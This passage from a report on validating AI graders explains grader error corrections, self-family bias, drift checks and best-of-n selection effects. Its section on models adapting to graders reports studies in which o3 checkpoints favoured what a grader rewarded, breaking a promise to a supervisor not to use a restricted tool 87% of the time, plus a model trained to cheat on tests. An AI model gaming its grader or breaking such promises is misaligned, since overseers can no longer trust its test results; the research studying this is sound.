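Such tests are often inconclusive. When Linsinger and colleagues compared three processed blood materials with 42 blood samples, 16 of their 22 assessments gave no clear answer. They also criticise an older rule that accepts a material if its results fall within the range predicted from patient samples. When two methods disagree widely on patient samples, that range is so broad that almost any material passes. Noisy human labels would widen the range in the same way, so almost any constructed answer would pass.

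Real samples are usually the safer choice. In *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, commercial control material was non-commutable or gave inconclusive results on all five instruments. Whole-blood samples prepared by the researchers were commutable on three or four of the five, depending on the glucose level.

### Validation sets that are too easy or too narrow

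A validation on real answers can still overestimate how well a grader will perform if those answers are easier to grade than later ones. Landesberg first tested a grader on responses of similar quality, where its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses raised the correlation to 0.82, although the grader's ability to separate similar responses had not changed. Leaving ties aside, it correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs with an unhelpful response, but only 67.6% of the pairs of similar responses.

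A validation set that covers a narrow range of scores doesn't show the grader's errors outside that range. Suppose a grader's scores rise by only 0.75 points for each one-point rise in true score, and it is right on average for answers worth 60. On a validation set with true scores from 55 to 65, its average error at each true score would be at most 1.25 points. If a better system later produces answers worth 85, the grader will give them 78.75 on average, which is 6.25 points too low.

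### Error rates that differ between models

The grader's error rates can differ between models even on the same questions, because models write differently and make different mistakes. This matters to developers who reduce the number of labels they need by measuring the error rates on one model's answers and using them to correct other models' pass rates.

Fiedler tested this shortcut on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final choice and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the graders' error rates, and based the shared correction only on Qwen's answers to them.

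The table shows the results for Mistral Large on biology. Youden's J is the share of good answers the grader passes minus the share of bad answers it passes.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Good answers passed | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Bad answers passed | 65.2% | 60.5% | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Pass rate, uncorrected | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
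| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

As a grader, Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma's good answers and almost none of Qwen's, so Qwen appeared to be ahead even though it was the weaker model. The shared correction then more than doubled this false lead, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the shared correction increased the false lead from 11.5 to 21.8 points.

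When two models share error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula for the difference between them reduces to:

corrected difference = difference between the grader's pass rates ÷ J

Dividing the difference by Qwen's J of 0.38 multiplies it by 2.6. A shared correction can't change which model is ahead as long as J is positive. Here the grader's verdicts had already reversed the order of the models, so the correction made the error larger.

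Fiedler also derives how far the new model's corrected pass rate will be from the truth:

bias = [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] ÷ J

Here θ is the new model's true pass rate, and J comes from the labelled model. Δq₁ is the share of good answers passed for the new model minus the same share for the labelled model, and Δq₀ is the corresponding difference in the share of bad answers failed. For Gemma, this gives [0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] ÷ 0.382, or −46 points. The actual error was −52 points, and the difference is probably due to chance error in the estimated rates.

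Fiedler proposes reporting ΔJ, the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval as a warning sign. For Mistral Large on biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval of −0.46 to −0.13, which excludes zero and so gave a clear warning. On mathematics, the interval was −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero and so gave no clear warning, even though the shared correction was misleading. It put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6, when the models were actually within 0.3 points of each other.

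Even if the true ΔJ is zero, a shared correction can bias the comparison between two models. Suppose a grader passes 90% of model A's good answers and 30% of its bad ones, and 80% of model B's good answers and 20% of its bad ones. J is 0.6 for both. If half of each model's answers are good, the grader passes 60% of A's and 50% of B's, and a shared correction turns this gap into a false 17-point lead for A. Developers therefore need to compare both error rates as well as J.

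Collecting labels for each model avoids the problem, but the resulting estimates may be imprecise. On biology, the separate Rogan–Gladen correction gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ ranked the models correctly with both graders, although its estimate of Gemma's lead was about three times too large. On mathematics, PPI++ came within about a point of the true value using the same total number of labels as the shared correction.

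A grader can also get the difference between two models' pass rates right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, when the true rates were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both pass rates were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them was almost exactly right.

### Preference for a grader's own family

A grader may favour answers from its own model or model family, which would give it different error rates for different models. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini grade its own solutions to short programming problems. Even after correction, its scores were 6.5 points out of 100 higher than automated tests justified. The cause could be a preference for its own style or a failure to notice the kinds of mistake it makes.

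A higher average score for a grader's own model family doesn't by itself show that the grader is biased, since that family's answers may be better. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separates bias from answer quality by having several graders score several models. The invented averages below illustrate the method.

| Grader | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Lead for A |
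|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader from family A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| AI grader from family B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Person | 7 | 6 | 1 |

We can't tell from the AI graders' scores alone which grader favours its own model family. Model A might be two points better, with only the second grader biased, or the models might be equal, with only the first biased. If the person treats both models fairly, A is one point better and each AI grader favours its own family by one point.

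Dubois and colleagues estimate all these effects together in one regression:

underlying score = baseline + grader's severity + model's quality + this grader's preference for this model

The regression also estimates the cut points that convert the underlying score to a mark from 1 to 10, because going from 9 to 10 may be harder than going from 5 to 6. A developer can use this one analysis to learn both which model is better and how the graders differ, with a range of plausible values for every effect. Further terms can represent answer length, question difficulty, or a general difference between people and AI graders.

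In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero because people gave higher marks than the AI graders throughout. Alpha rose substantially once the analysis adjusted for each grader's severity.

The paper uses only simulated data, so it offers a method but no evidence of how common favouritism is. In its self-preference example, the ranges for the key effects still overlapped. The method also needs at least one grader who is fair to both models. If human graders share an AI grader's preference for one model's style, the regression will count that preference as quality.

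### Checking for change over time

An AI grader with a new model version or a new prompt is a new instrument, even if the product name stays the same. In Sunkavalli's study, two versions of Claude Sonnet marked essays so differently that a correction fitted to the older version would have been badly wrong for the newer one.

Laboratories watch for such changes by measuring the same control material at intervals. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process* explains why this material should behave like a patient sample. AI developers can keep a set of real answers and grade it again on a schedule and after every update. Text does not spoil, so the set doesn't need the processing that makes blood materials behave differently from patient samples.

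Suppose a developer keeps 50 answers and has the grader score them again later. If the grader's repeat scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the average scores of two runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 9/50), or 0.6 points. A shift of more than 1.8 points, three times that, is very unlikely to be chance. The developer needs no new labels because the answers' true scores have not changed.

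An update can change individual scores without changing the average. If it makes the grader 5 points more generous to half the answers and 5 points harsher to the rest, the average will stay the same, but the standard deviation of the differences between the two runs will rise from 4.2 to 6.6 points. A control check should therefore include both the average and the standard deviation.

Control answers can't show whether the material the grader receives has changed. If scores rise for new answers but stay level for control answers, the new answers may be better, or they may contain more of the errors that the grader misses. Distinguishing between these explanations requires fresh reference labels for the new answers.

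### Choosing the answer with the highest score

When an answer is selected for its high score, that score tends to overstate its quality, even if the grader is unbiased and nothing else has changed. Suppose the true scores of 100 answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the grader's independent errors do too. The grader's scores then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or 7.07 points. If the true scores and errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations, or 17.7 points, above the mean. True quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that lead, about 8.9 points, is error.

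| Number of answers | Highest score, above average | True score of that answer, above average | Overstatement | Best true score available, above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 12.5 |

The grader's average over all 100 answers is still right. Only the highest score is misleading, because the answer that receives it usually has a large error in its favour.

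Grading the winner again fully corrects the overestimate only if the new errors are independent of the old ones. Suppose that, of the error variance of 25, 16 comes from errors that the grader repeats every time and 9 from random scatter. A second score from the same grader would still be too high by 5.7 points on average, which is 16/25 of the original 8.9-point overestimate. A score from an unbiased person whose errors are unrelated to the grader's would not be too high on average.

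Selection is still worthwhile in this example, because the chosen answer gains 8.9 of the 12.5 points that a perfect choice would gain. That share, 71%, equals the correlation between the grader's scores and the true scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the share equals the correlation for any number of answers, as long as the correlation is calculated only among answers to the same prompt.

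Landesberg's results fit this rule well. Five graders each scored four responses to each of about 500 prompts. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each grader achieved.

| Grader | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
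| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation across all answers, the usual validation figure, overstated every grader's performance. In the main test of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 chose the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Correcting a grader's bias does little to help it select the best answer. When Landesberg rescaled the graders' scores to match the reference, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the improvement from selection barely changed because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order. Asking the grader to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate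 scores.

A grader validated on pairs may also be less accurate when it has more candidates to choose from. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of graders for AI research agents, accuracy dropped when the grader had to find one verified record among four to seven flawed ones instead of comparing it with a single alternative. Each additional flawed record is another one the grader might mistakenly score highest.

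### Models that adapt to the grader

Unlike a blood sample, whose composition does not depend on the analyser, a model changes when it is trained on a grader's scores. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent, including those that score well only because the grader is wrong about them.

Suppose a grader passes 5% of ordinary wrong answers but 80% of wrong answers that cite invented sources. Before training, 2% of a model's wrong answers cite such sources, so the overall false-accept rate is 6.5%. If training raises that share to 50%, the rate becomes 42.5%. A control check on retained answers would not detect this increase, because the grader has not changed.

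Some models also appear to take into account what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version from late in the run answered 4.

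To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one coding style and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A wider gap between the copies, with each favoring the style its own documents attributed to graders, meant that the model was following the grader more. This gap tended to grow over the training run, while the gaps for pairs of authorities that did not include a grader changed much less.

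The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that they reward honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%.

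The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. The gap was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original model.

These experiments measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, not how often graders are wrong. Released models, which do get safety training, may behave differently. But if a model keeps its promises only when it expects a reward for honesty, its test results will not predict what it does when it expects no grading, even if the grader scores every test answer correctly.

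### When an earlier validation can be reused

Landesberg and Narayan found that a correction fitted to one system's answers can work for some other systems. They fitted a correction to GPT-4.1-nano's scores for answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then applied it to four more systems answering the same 4,961 prompts. They detected no average error for a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, or the larger Llama 3.1 405B. But the correction overrated the fourth system, which was designed to give poor, confusing answers, by 31 points out of 100.

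The reference scores in that study came from GPT-5. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and the grader, so the two may share errors, and the correction might transfer less well if the reference labels came from humans.

Whether a correction still works depends on what has changed. Landesberg and Narayan varied the mix of good and bad answers in the labelled set and confirmed Lee and colleagues' point that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works after such a change. When 30% of the labelled answers were good, against about 51% in the test set, Rogan–Gladen remained nearly unbiased, while Landesberg and Narayan's own method was off by 14 points. When the mixes matched, their method gave intervals about nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's.

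Checking whether a correction still holds requires new labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new system or period and testing whether the average error of the corrected scores is zero. With few labels, a system can pass that test because the estimate is imprecise. If the errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 labels give a 95% interval of ±5.5 points. A stricter rule, like the one for commutability, requires the whole interval to lie within an acceptable difference. If that difference is 5 points, an unbiased correction needs about 170 labels for an 80% chance of passing. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel, so the developer should also check high and low scores separately.

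These checks require labels, which reduces the savings from reusing a validation. Fiedler accepts this trade-off, and suggests that once a grader's error rates have been shown to be stable across a set of models, developers can use a shared correction in later evaluations of those models. Developers can also use the labels from these checks in a PPI++ estimate of the new model's pass rate.

If a developer has trained a model on the grader's scores, labels from before the training provide little evidence of how well the grader scores the model's later answers. New labels have to cover those answers, and they should come from people or tests that played no part in the training.
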